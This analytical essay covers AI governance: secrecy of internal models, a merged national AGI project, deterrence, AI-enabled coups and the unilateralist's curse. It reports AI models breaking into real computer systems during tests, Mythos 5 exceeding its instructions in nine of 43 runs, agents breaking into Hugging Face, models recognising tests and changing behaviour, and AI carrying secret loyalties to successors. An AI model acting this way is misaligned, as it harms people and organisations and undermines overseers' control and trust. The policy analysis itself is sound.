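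Defenders of secrecy can answer that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Germany and Japan, the enemies at the time. Soviet spying on the project shows that a good spy service can defeat secrecy, but not that one always will. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out what American laboratories are doing despite any secrecy. If he is right, hiding capability levels mostly keeps them from American voters rather than from China.

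His argument is weaker for other American companies, which can't spy as well as a state can. News of a breakthrough could show them what to try next. In the 2013 race model, teams that know each other's strength also take more risks than teams that know nothing. Kokotajlo replies that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can. That is plausible for companies that spend all the money they can raise, but it would no longer be true if they agreed to slow down. Secrecy would then create a different problem, because the slowdown could last only if each competitor saw the others' progress soon enough.

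Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which companies keep model weights secure but share knowledge about the models. Once a company's AI passed an agreed score, the company would publish the best results of its internal models and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using. It would also publish its safety case, the argument and evidence that the AI isn't endangering people, and let employees criticise it publicly without permission. He expects this to put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem. He accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner, and that the same few people would still make the decisions. Ten thousand users would also give spies many ways in, so the monitoring would have to be good.

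### Models that never leave the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that secret training could happen without anyone planning it. A company may gain more from using AI that can do the work of AI researchers than from selling it, and keeping it off the market denies rivals its help. The report found only thin evidence that this had started. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and kept Voice Engine, a voice-copying system, unreleased for more than a year.

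Their worked example shows how much a company could hide. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, and that AI researchers raise the yearly gain from 3-fold to 9-fold. A year of progress at the old pace then takes a time $t$, in years, such that

$$9^t = 3, \quad\text{so}\quad t = 0.5.$$

Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold gain a year, and progress that used to take a year would take four months. METR also found a rough doubling at Anthropic for capabilities as a whole. At double speed, a company that keeps a model internal for six months is hiding about a year of progress at the old pace.

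Internal models may be less safe than released ones, as well as more capable. Staff often experiment with versions that never refuse a request. A model that helps to build its successor needs access to computing clusters and code, and perhaps to the software meant to monitor it. Companies also have less commercial reason to make a model safe when no customer will see it. The law does little to correct this, because most duties begin when a company releases a model to outsiders, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out. However, Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could be read to include internal use.

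Under a proposal called targeted transparency, a company would give selected employees and government agencies a document on a powerful model's capabilities, test results and safeguards before staff start using it. This would reveal less to rivals than Kokotajlo's plan, but it would not address the case he fears most, in which the government is in on the secret.

Someone planning for a fast takeoff can't dismiss a secret intelligence explosion on the grounds that it seems to require a sudden jump in capability, because their own case for secrecy assumes the same jump. One reader of *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this objection and added that such valuable progress would attract many competitors. The objection is fair from someone who expects a gradual takeoff.

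The choice became a practical one in late 2026. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

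Withholding a model protects people from users who would misuse it, but not from a model that breaks out of its restrictions, and such a model may have its widest access inside the company. Internal use also drives recursive self-improvement, so a company that stops releasing models without slowing down keeps much of the danger, while most of the people who could have observed it no longer can. The company can still publish what it knows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an unreleased model known only as Model 2, which Anthropic judged slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, its strongest named model at the time.

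### Signs that secrecy is hiding errors

Companies have good reasons to hide information that would help someone build or misuse a dangerous AI, but the same secrecy can also hide a company's mistakes. Someone reading a secretive plan therefore needs ways to tell, from outside the company, which of the two it is hiding.

One sign that secrecy is misleading the public is that people who see the full evidence come away more worried than people who see only the public version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) found this in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Working for METR, they read the internal version of the report, in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because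 of the safeguards. Examples missing from the public version led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There may have been a good reason to omit these examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. Even so, the public got too favourable a picture, and Anthropic could have corrected it by stating a weaker conclusion about its monitoring without giving the examples.

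A company's terms for outside reviewers can also indicate what it wants to protect. Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions. The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing information. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement about redactions. Such a statement doesn't reveal technical methods, so a company that refuses to allow one is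 probably protecting something else.

Preparing for outside review can also expose mistakes that a company's own search misses. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR, an outside reviewer. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. There is no sign that anyone hid it. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Tests run by outsiders can expose problems too. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that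 Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions, in ways that affected real people and organisations, in nine of 43 test runs.

A company that reports no errors deserves more suspicion than one that reports several. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its automated safety filters that it had previously missed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses other admissions, including a case in which AI agents worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic didn't have to reveal these, and it might still have left out something worse. But critics who treat each admission as proof of unusual carelessness give other companies a reason not to disclose their own errors.

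Another warning sign is a mismatch between the stated threat and the people shut out. If a planner cites Chinese spies as the reason for hiding capability levels from legislators, it is fair to ask what the spies don't already know and how they would learn it from a legislator. The Manhattan Project's managers also wanted secrecy to protect their funding, and a modern laboratory that fears regulation has a similar motive.

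Secrecy about a flaw should also have an end date. People who find a flaw in software usually give its maker 90 days to fix it, and sometimes 30 more, before publishing the details. Once users have installed the fix, those details do little to help an attacker. A developer that still won't describe the flaw then is mostly protecting its reputation.

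## Judging a plan to put development into one project

Merging the leading laboratories into a single project under government control is appealing partly because one organisation can keep a secret more easily than five. Supporters also expect a merger to end the race between American companies and give the country a lead large enough to use some of it for safety work. These gains could be real, but other governments would react to the project, and whoever ran it would hold a great deal of power at home.

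### What supporters want from a merger

The idea has had official backing since November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme aimed at American leadership in AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report, which listed the programme first among ten key recommendations. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence orders. The recommendation sets no safety conditions and doesn't require the companies to merge.

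Aschenbrenner goes further in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that the government will be in charge by 2027 or 2028, that the leading laboratories will merge more or less voluntarily, and that a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. He thinks the arrangement could resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing more than outright nationalisation. As of December 2026 this hasn't happened, and the White House Accord left its signatories as separate companies.

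He presents the project mainly as a forecast, but he also argues for it. He thinks security alone would justify it, because no private company can hold off a determined state's spies, and a lead disappears once somebody copies the weights. He also wants elected officials in command of what he expects to be the most powerful weapon ever built, and someone able to make hard decisions fast. He writes that regulation may be enough if AI develops slowly, but that an intelligence explosion would be more like fighting a war, with life-or-death decisions based on ambiguous data. His preference for a project over regulation therefore depends heavily on a fast takeoff, although his worry about spies would also apply to a gradual one.

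The lead matters most for safety. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter, Aschenbrenner contrasts a lead of two years with one of two months. A country two months ahead can't stop without risking its lead. A country with a comfortable lead could delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend).

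### How much of this a merger would deliver

Economic theory gives some support to the claim about racing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's total resources are fixed, spreading them over more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and makes disaster more likely once AGI arrives. In a market below a critical size, firms can expect to gain from reaching AGI even after allowing for disaster. Above that size, they expect to lose but race anyway because, as in Tan's model, staying out wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe.

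In this model, extra money always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical size, because they can spend on safety as well as speed, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, according to UChicago Harris (2026). The Commission would support the leading companies without reducing their number, which could increase the danger if the market is already crowded.

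A merger helps less if a foreign rival stays outside it, and Gan's formula for the reduction in danger that a racing laboratory demands from a month's delay shows how much less. With $N$ equal laboratories and Gan's main values, it comes to

$$0.25\% \times N + 3.75\% \times (N-1).$$

Three American companies and one equally strong Chinese company would each require a reduction of 12.25% to agree to wait. If the American companies merged, the two remaining racers would each require 4.25%. A project with no rival would require 0.25%. The merger therefore removes about two-thirds of the pressure, but the merged project still requires 17 times the reduction it would without the Chinese competitor. The pressure would be lower if the project were far ahead, and higher if China responded by speeding up. A common speed limit for the three American companies could remove the contest among them just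 as well, without putting everything under one director.

The argument from security is harder to settle. Suppose each of three laboratories has a 30% chance of losing its best model to spies, independently of the others. The chance that at least one loses it is

$$1 - 0.7^3 = 0.66,$$

or 66%. A merged project would be the world's most attractive target, but it would still be safer than the three together unless its own risk rose above 66%. These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out another option. If the intelligence agencies helped each separate company to reduce its risk to 10%, the combined risk would be 27%. Aschenbrenner makes a good case that laboratories will need the state's help against spies, but the state could help three of them.

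Merging the laboratories could also use up much of America's lead. For example, America might be a year ahead when it decides to merge them. Vetting and moving the staff and combining their code might take three months, and a rival alarmed by the merger might work hard enough to halve the remaining nine. That would leave four and a half months, too little for the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner has in mind. Even if the project had enough time for the delay, its leaders might not use it. By late 1944 Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the Manhattan Project didn't slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, and almost everyone else carried on.

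### How rivals would react

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue against a country racing to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. According to Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, they reason that nobody could hide such a programme and that other states would treat it as a threat, much as Katzke and Futerman do.

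They propose deterrence instead. If one state comes close to dominating the others through superintelligence, its rivals threaten to sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres and power supplies. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it is already the default situation, because any major power could sabotage another's training runs. States could make it more stable by agreeing which projects are acceptable, allowing inspections and placing data centres far from cities. They hope nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe.

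Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the argument into steps and puts a number on each. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that America would back down to avoid a world war. He multiplies these to get about 25% for deterrence working. The same figures also give the other outcomes:

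| If the United States seeks superintelligence alone | Chance |
|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects it but causes no serious delay | 28% |
| China causes a serious delay and America backs down | 25% |
| China causes a serious delay and America presses on | 17% |

On these figures, a single project has a 42% chance of losing six months or more to foreign attack. The danger of war is also greatest in the last row. Delaney warns that the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects America to hit back hard, so the table is only a rough guide.

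Critics doubt that such deterrence could be stable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI development has no equally clear event to trigger a response. A state could keep enlarging its data centres in steps too small to justify a strike. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the current proposal doesn't meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. Mowshowitz adds that both sides would have to believe in superintelligence and in the other's willingness to act. North Korea got the bomb by correctly judging that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

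Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics by defending the original claim that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. An unclear line can also deter. Delaney notes that Russia doesn't know exactly what a jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, and that this uncertainty still makes Russia more careful.

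The critics' doubts are only a limited reason to worry less about an attack on a single project. Sabotage may fail to produce a lasting standoff, and some critics give reasons to think that states would hesitate to attack at all. But a government can attack without a clear red line or a well-designed system of threats, and confused signals might even make an attack more likely.

Rendall and colleagues list three risks of a race: a rival may win, war may break out, and AI may escape human control. Sabotage could lead to war, and so could overconfidence. An AI programme's strength can't be counted the way missiles can, so two governments could each believe that they would win a fight. They might also let AI take part in decisions about nuclear weapons so that they can react faster. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a conflict to begin.

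Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and it is hard to picture a country attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see a rival's intelligence explosion happening. The danger to a single project would therefore be greatest during the fast takeoff that its supporters expect.

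Aschenbrenner's answer to foreign alarm is that America and its allies would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively, and other countries would give up their own projects. He compares this arrangement to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and calls it the only path that has been shown to work. But America negotiated the treaty with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, long after its monopoly on the bomb had ended. The history is therefore weak support for a monopoly and better evidence that armed rivals can cooperate to keep other states from getting the bomb.

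### What China's conduct shows

Supporters of a national project often say that China has left America no choice. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, found little public sign that China was talking or acting as if it meant to reach superintelligence first, and nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who traces the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain if the government believes this story. The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

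The Commission describes large Chinese subsidies for advanced manufacturing and lists AI with chips, aircraft, batteries and robots as fields in which China wants self-sufficiency and global dominance. This is evidence of an ambitious industrial policy, but a country could follow such a policy for decades without trying to build superintelligence. Delaney also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

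In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected China to make an all-out effort once its leaders understood what was at stake, and he thought it could catch up by stealing algorithms and building power stations. In the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the whole United States has. His forecast could still come true. Rendall and colleagues cite a news report from October 2025 that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence, and a secret programme would leave few public traces.

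The evidence supports watching China closely and preparing for a possible race, but not telling Congress that the race has already begun. A merger could help to start one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. If America's best-known AI researchers all disappeared into a secure facility, Chinese analysts could draw a similar conclusion even more easily.

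### Who would control the project

Aschenbrenner's main fear about power is that private companies will have too much of it. He thinks the head of a company with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the American government, and that the special governance structures of AI laboratories failed the first time anyone tested them. The state, he argues, is restrained by courts, a constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders, and these checks have lasted for centuries. He doesn't think companies need their own superintelligence to keep the government in check, just as they don't need their own nuclear weapons to do so.

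This is a serious argument, but several of those protections work only because governments need people. Generals and soldiers can refuse orders, and a president can't rule if enough officials stay at home. Aschenbrenner recognises this when he writes that dictators could use obedient robot soldiers and police to end the risk of coups and popular revolts. He also notes in a footnote that the head of a company wouldn't need employees' cooperation in a coup, since AI would have replaced most of them. Both points would also apply to an American president or the director of the project.

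Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three routes by which a small group could take power:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him personally, and so no longer depends on people who might refuse.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside the project trains its AI to serve them while appearing to serve everyone. If that AI helps to build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on, and it may end up in the army's systems before anyone finds it.
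- **Exclusive access.** A few people have sole use of AI that is far better than anything else at hacking, strategy, persuasion or designing weapons, and they use it to plan and carry out a coup.

A merger could make a coup easier in three ways. A single chain of command would let one leader take control of more. A hidden loyalty planted in the only leading model would reach every institution that used it, and outsiders would have no equally capable AI to look for it. A successful project would also, almost by definition, have exclusive access to the most capable AI. But separate companies give more people the chance to attempt a coup, and a government project could vet and monitor its staff better than most companies do. Better vetting and monitoring would make an attempt less likely, especially by a junior employee, but would do little to stop the people who direct the vetting.

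Hadshar weighed one western project against several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). She found a merger's effect on security unclear, and its effect on racing unclear too, since it would end competition among western companies but might intensify the race with China. She found it much clearer that a merger would concentrate power, so she tentatively concluded against one. A reader who thinks theft is nearly certain without a merger, or who trusts the American state much more than its companies, could reasonably disagree.

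### Whether alignment suits a crash programme

The comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests that enough money, talent and urgency can make superintelligence safe in time. *Against the Manhattan Project Framing of AI Alignment* (2026), by the philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung, questions five assumptions that people who hold this view tend to make: alignment is something an AI either has or lacks, it is a single natural category, it is mainly a technical problem, researchers can realistically solve it, and success can be clearly measured. Friederich and Dung worry that these assumptions encourage faster development than is responsible.

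The last assumption matters most for a project with a deadline. When the Manhattan Project tested its first bomb in July 1945, everyone present knew within a second that it worked. But an AI that behaves well in a test may behave differently afterwards. Rendall and colleagues point out that leading systems can often recognise a test and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A director under pressure could therefore sincerely declare success too early. A laboratory also cannot settle by experiment whose intentions the AI should follow if the president, Congress and the public want different things.

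The atomic scientists also had a much better idea of what they needed to do than AI developers do. When the full effort began, they knew what a bomb required and roughly how to make the material for it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. A programme organised for speed would reach that point sooner.

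Supporters can fairly argue that some of the work suits a crash programme, such as protecting data centres and giving safety researchers far more computing power. Aschenbrenner expects neither the problems nor their solutions to be clear in advance. He wants a chain of command because someone will have to decide under those conditions whether to delay the next training run, and he admits that a government project might not be competent to make that decision. A single director could stop all development with one order, whereas no company can stop its rivals. But that director would be running a programme that Congress had funded to win a race. Private laboratories can sometimes stop too. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its development after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

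### Checks that would have to come first

Aschenbrenner wants more openness than the Manhattan Project had. He suggests that the Senate confirm key officials, and he thinks it was wrong to hide the project from Congress and even the vice president. He would bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies, partly to act as a check. His model is the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their atomic work and not to use the bomb against others without each other's consent. Allied consent would be a valuable check, but the precedent is discouraging, because in 1946 Congress barred the sharing of atomic secrets and Britain had to build its own bomb. Allies would need something that an American law couldn't take away, such as their own copies of the model or physical control over some of the computers.

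Senate confirmation would also do little against a hidden loyalty in the AI. To find one, inspectors who don't answer to the project's director would need access to the training data, the code and the model itself, as well as AI good enough to help them search. The AI should refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and no single person should be able to retrain it to remove that refusal. Congress and the courts need access to models about as capable as those the president uses so that they can understand what they are supervising.

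The law that creates the project should specify when the project must use its lead to slow down for safety. It could list test results that would stop the next training run, and give an outside body the power to enforce the stop. Without such a rule, anyone who wanted a pause would have to justify it against the latest intelligence about China. The project should also publish methods for keeping AI under control. Rendall and colleagues note that America told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it had nothing to gain from a Soviet accident. America would likewise gain nothing if a Chinese superintelligence escaped human control. But some alignment methods also make AI more capable, so the project would need to review those more closely before publishing them.

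Reassuring rivals is the hardest part. Delaney suggests that America could forbid its AI to help overthrow foreign governments, and require it to block attempts to build a successor without that rule. He doubts that any promise made beforehand can bind a country once it holds a decisive advantage. Inspections that let China see how far the project has got would help more, because they would give China time to respond, but they would also expose the project to spying.

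All of this has to be in place before the merger. Once the project has the best AI and the support of the security services, its leaders can resist new limits or outlast the people proposing them. Aschenbrenner thinks that if a government project is inevitable, it should start a couple of years early to leave time to prepare, and those years would be the time to pass these laws. He also complained in 2024 that hardly anyone had worked out how the checks and balances would operate.

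If Congress won't agree to these limits, the government can still get some of the same gains without a merger by protecting each company's model weights and setting a common limit on how fast they all develop AI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can help even if private firms keep working and it doesn't finish first, because its presence can lead those firms to be more careful.

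## Deciding whether to act alone

If AI developers merged into one project, one director would make the most serious decisions. While they stay separate, any of them can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous method or using a powerful AI to shut down its rivals. Even if they all want what is best for the world, they will take such harmful steps too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

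In their model, $N$ actors consider the same act. Its true value to everyone is $V$, which nobody knows. Each actor's estimate is $V$ plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $V$ is −1, the act does harm, and an actor goes ahead only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 16%. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is

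$$1 - 0.841^N,$$

which is 16% for one actor, 50% for four, 58% for five and 82% for ten.

No actor in this model is selfish or biased. The average of their five estimates is usually close to the truth, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate. The largest of five errors averages about 1.16, which is just enough to make an act worth −1 look good to the most optimistic actor. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Good acts are rarely missed, because if $V$ is +1, all five actors would have to be too pessimistic for nothing to happen, which has a chance of about one in 10,000.

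### Three remedies

Well-meaning actors can pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If five actors average their estimates and act on the result, the chance of the harmful act falls from 58% to about 1%. But people often disagree even after a full discussion, and sharing the information is sometimes the dangerous act itself.

An actor that can't consult anyone can still adjust its own estimate. Its decision matters only if nobody else would act, so it should estimate the act's value as if everyone else had considered it and declined. Sensible bidders at an auction lower their bids for the same reason, since the winner is usually whoever overestimated the prize most. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an actor should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four, assuming that the true values of such acts are normally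 distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Four actors who follow this rule carry out an act worth −1 only 9% of the time instead of 50%, but they miss an act worth +1 about 6% of the time.

The last remedy is to defer to the group. Actors keep their own opinions but let the law or a vote decide, or act only if they think a majority would approve. If five actors vote, a majority backs the harmful act only 3% of the time. Even letting the tallest person decide would bring the risk back down to 16%. American biologists used a version of this remedy in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

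The result of a vote also depends on who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to carry out an act only because they judged it harmful and so never developed them. A vote among the leading AI companies would leave out everyone who decided that building such AI was too dangerous, along with the billions of people it would affect.

### What expecting a fast takeoff changes

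Someone who expects a takeoff within weeks has little time for any of this. The biologists' pause lasted more than half a year, which is longer than many imagined takeoffs. Secrecy makes consultation even harder, and an actor that doesn't know how many others face the same choice can't work out how far to adjust its own estimate.

A fast takeoff also makes the actors' estimates less accurate, because nobody has seen an AI of this kind before and there is little time to test it. If the standard deviation of their errors doubles from 1 to 2, the chance that at least one of five actors carries out the harmful act rises from 58% to 84%.

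The acts also become harder to undo. The unilateralist's curse is milder for reversible acts, although people still waste resources reversing them and may not notice the damage in time. But someone who expects a fast takeoff will say that waiting is irreversible too, because the chance to act may never return. That is a fair reply if the danger of waiting is real, but it doesn't lessen the curse, because the actor who most overrates that danger will be the first to act.

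Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which fear of a rival led a scientist to share a dangerous idea. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who later resigned from the Manhattan Project, realised that a uranium chain reaction might produce an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this started Britain's atomic project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Other physicists were probably close to the same discovery, so keeping silent might not have changed much.

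The unilateralist's curse can remain even if a fast takeoff leaves only one actor far enough ahead to do anything drastic. It would disappear if chance alone decided who came first, but a developer that sees little danger in its own AI will probably take fewer precautions and move faster, so the winner is more likely to be an optimist. Several people inside the winning company may also be able to act without the others' consent.

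### Blocking a good plan

The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block a joint action. Suppose five developers are considering a joint slowdown whose value is +1, and it goes ahead only if all of them agree. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, so there is a 58% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto that each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council holds.

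*The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, applies the curse to censorship. A reviewer who can block publication is in the same position as an author who can publish, so a planner can't assume that refusing is the cautious choice. A commenter adds that a veto matters less if others can go ahead without the person who objects. Four of five developers might therefore plan a slowdown that can begin without the fifth, if the fifth is too weak to cancel the benefit.

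### Whether acting alone does harm on balance

Bostrom and colleagues raise the strongest objection themselves. They admit that many advances began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and that following their own advice in the past might not have made the world better. Most of the people who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, presumably thought it wrong to do so, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas concede that their argument seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They also warn that better cooperation can strengthen groups that are already too powerful, such as a cartel of mafia bosses.

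They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that in Ellsberg's case a fairer vote would have included the public. They add that the curse may also have offset excessive deference to authority in the past, but that such deference is weaker in science today.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways already hold people back, so a general rule of conformity would only slow progress. It cites Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. It says that anyone who opposes a particular act should argue from that act's specific harms.

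This argument is persuasive for most of life, where others can correct a mistake. Commenters reply that some new technologies let lone actors permanently damage the whole world, which few could do before. Petrov is also an odd example for a defender of drastic action to use, since his independent judgement helped prevent a drastic action. One commenter's suggestion to think alone but act together is a good compromise.

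Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions often manage the problem without anyone thinking about it. A chemist can safely send a promising but doubtful drug on for testing because later trials exist to catch the dangerous ones. Markets likewise benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong, who also worked on the 2013 race model, thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he wrote that future AI would belong to all three groups. A reader can therefore ask what would catch the mistake if a plan's author turned out to be wrong. A secret plan usually has no check comparable to the chemist's later trials.

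*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses game theory to show that the unilateralist's curse depends on actors naively following their own estimates. In its example, fifteen scientists must each decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and each one's impression of it is right 75% of the time. If everyone with a favourable impression publishes, a harmful paper gets published 99% of the time. Always staying silent doesn't solve this, because silence would then reveal nothing about the others' impressions, and a scientist with a favourable one should publish after all. In equilibrium, each scientist with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper then gets published about 43% of the time, compared with 2% under a majority vote. Careful reasoning therefore weakens the curse, but much less than talking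 to each other would.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Real actors read the same papers and talk to the same people, so their errors aren't independent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model groups in which part of each member's error is common to all. With five actors and an act worth −1, their model gives these chances that the act goes ahead:

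| Correlation between errors | Any one actor can decide | A majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, since five people who think alike are less likely to include one extreme optimist. They also make voting less effective as a remedy. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of voters would still approve the harmful act about 8% of the time. A group whose members all expect a fast takeoff may therefore gain little protection from voting, because a vote can't correct an assumption that all the voters share. The group would gain more by consulting people who reject the assumption.

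Asking several AI systems for advice may not help much either, because they can all agree on a wrong answer. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and computer code. Errors by openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6, and repeated answers from a single model were nearly identical. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. All fourteen are wrong together on about 1.5% of questions, compared with about one in 20 million if their errors were independent.

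### The case for a pivotal act

The most drastic way of acting alone is a pivotal act to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky argued for one in *AGI Ruin* in 2022. He said people can't just decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He expected that two years after the leader could destroy the world, five other actors could too, and that the big developers would only delay this if they all held back. He also thought it wasn't enough for the leader to build a weak, safe AI, because somebody else would later build a strong one.

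He concludes that the leader must use AI to do something large enough to stop the others. An AI too weak to be dangerous can't do this, so the leader needs a more powerful one, which is dangerous unless its builders have made it safe. His usual example is destroying the world's graphics processors, which he intends as a slight overestimate of the power needed.

One commenter on Critch's first post questions whether stopping everyone else is necessary. A safe AI that was well ahead might instead strengthen the world's defences, deter attacks and help rivals reach agreements. Whether that would be enough depends on how much easier it is to attack with advanced AI than to defend against it, which nobody knows. Yudkowsky assumes attackers have a very large advantage.

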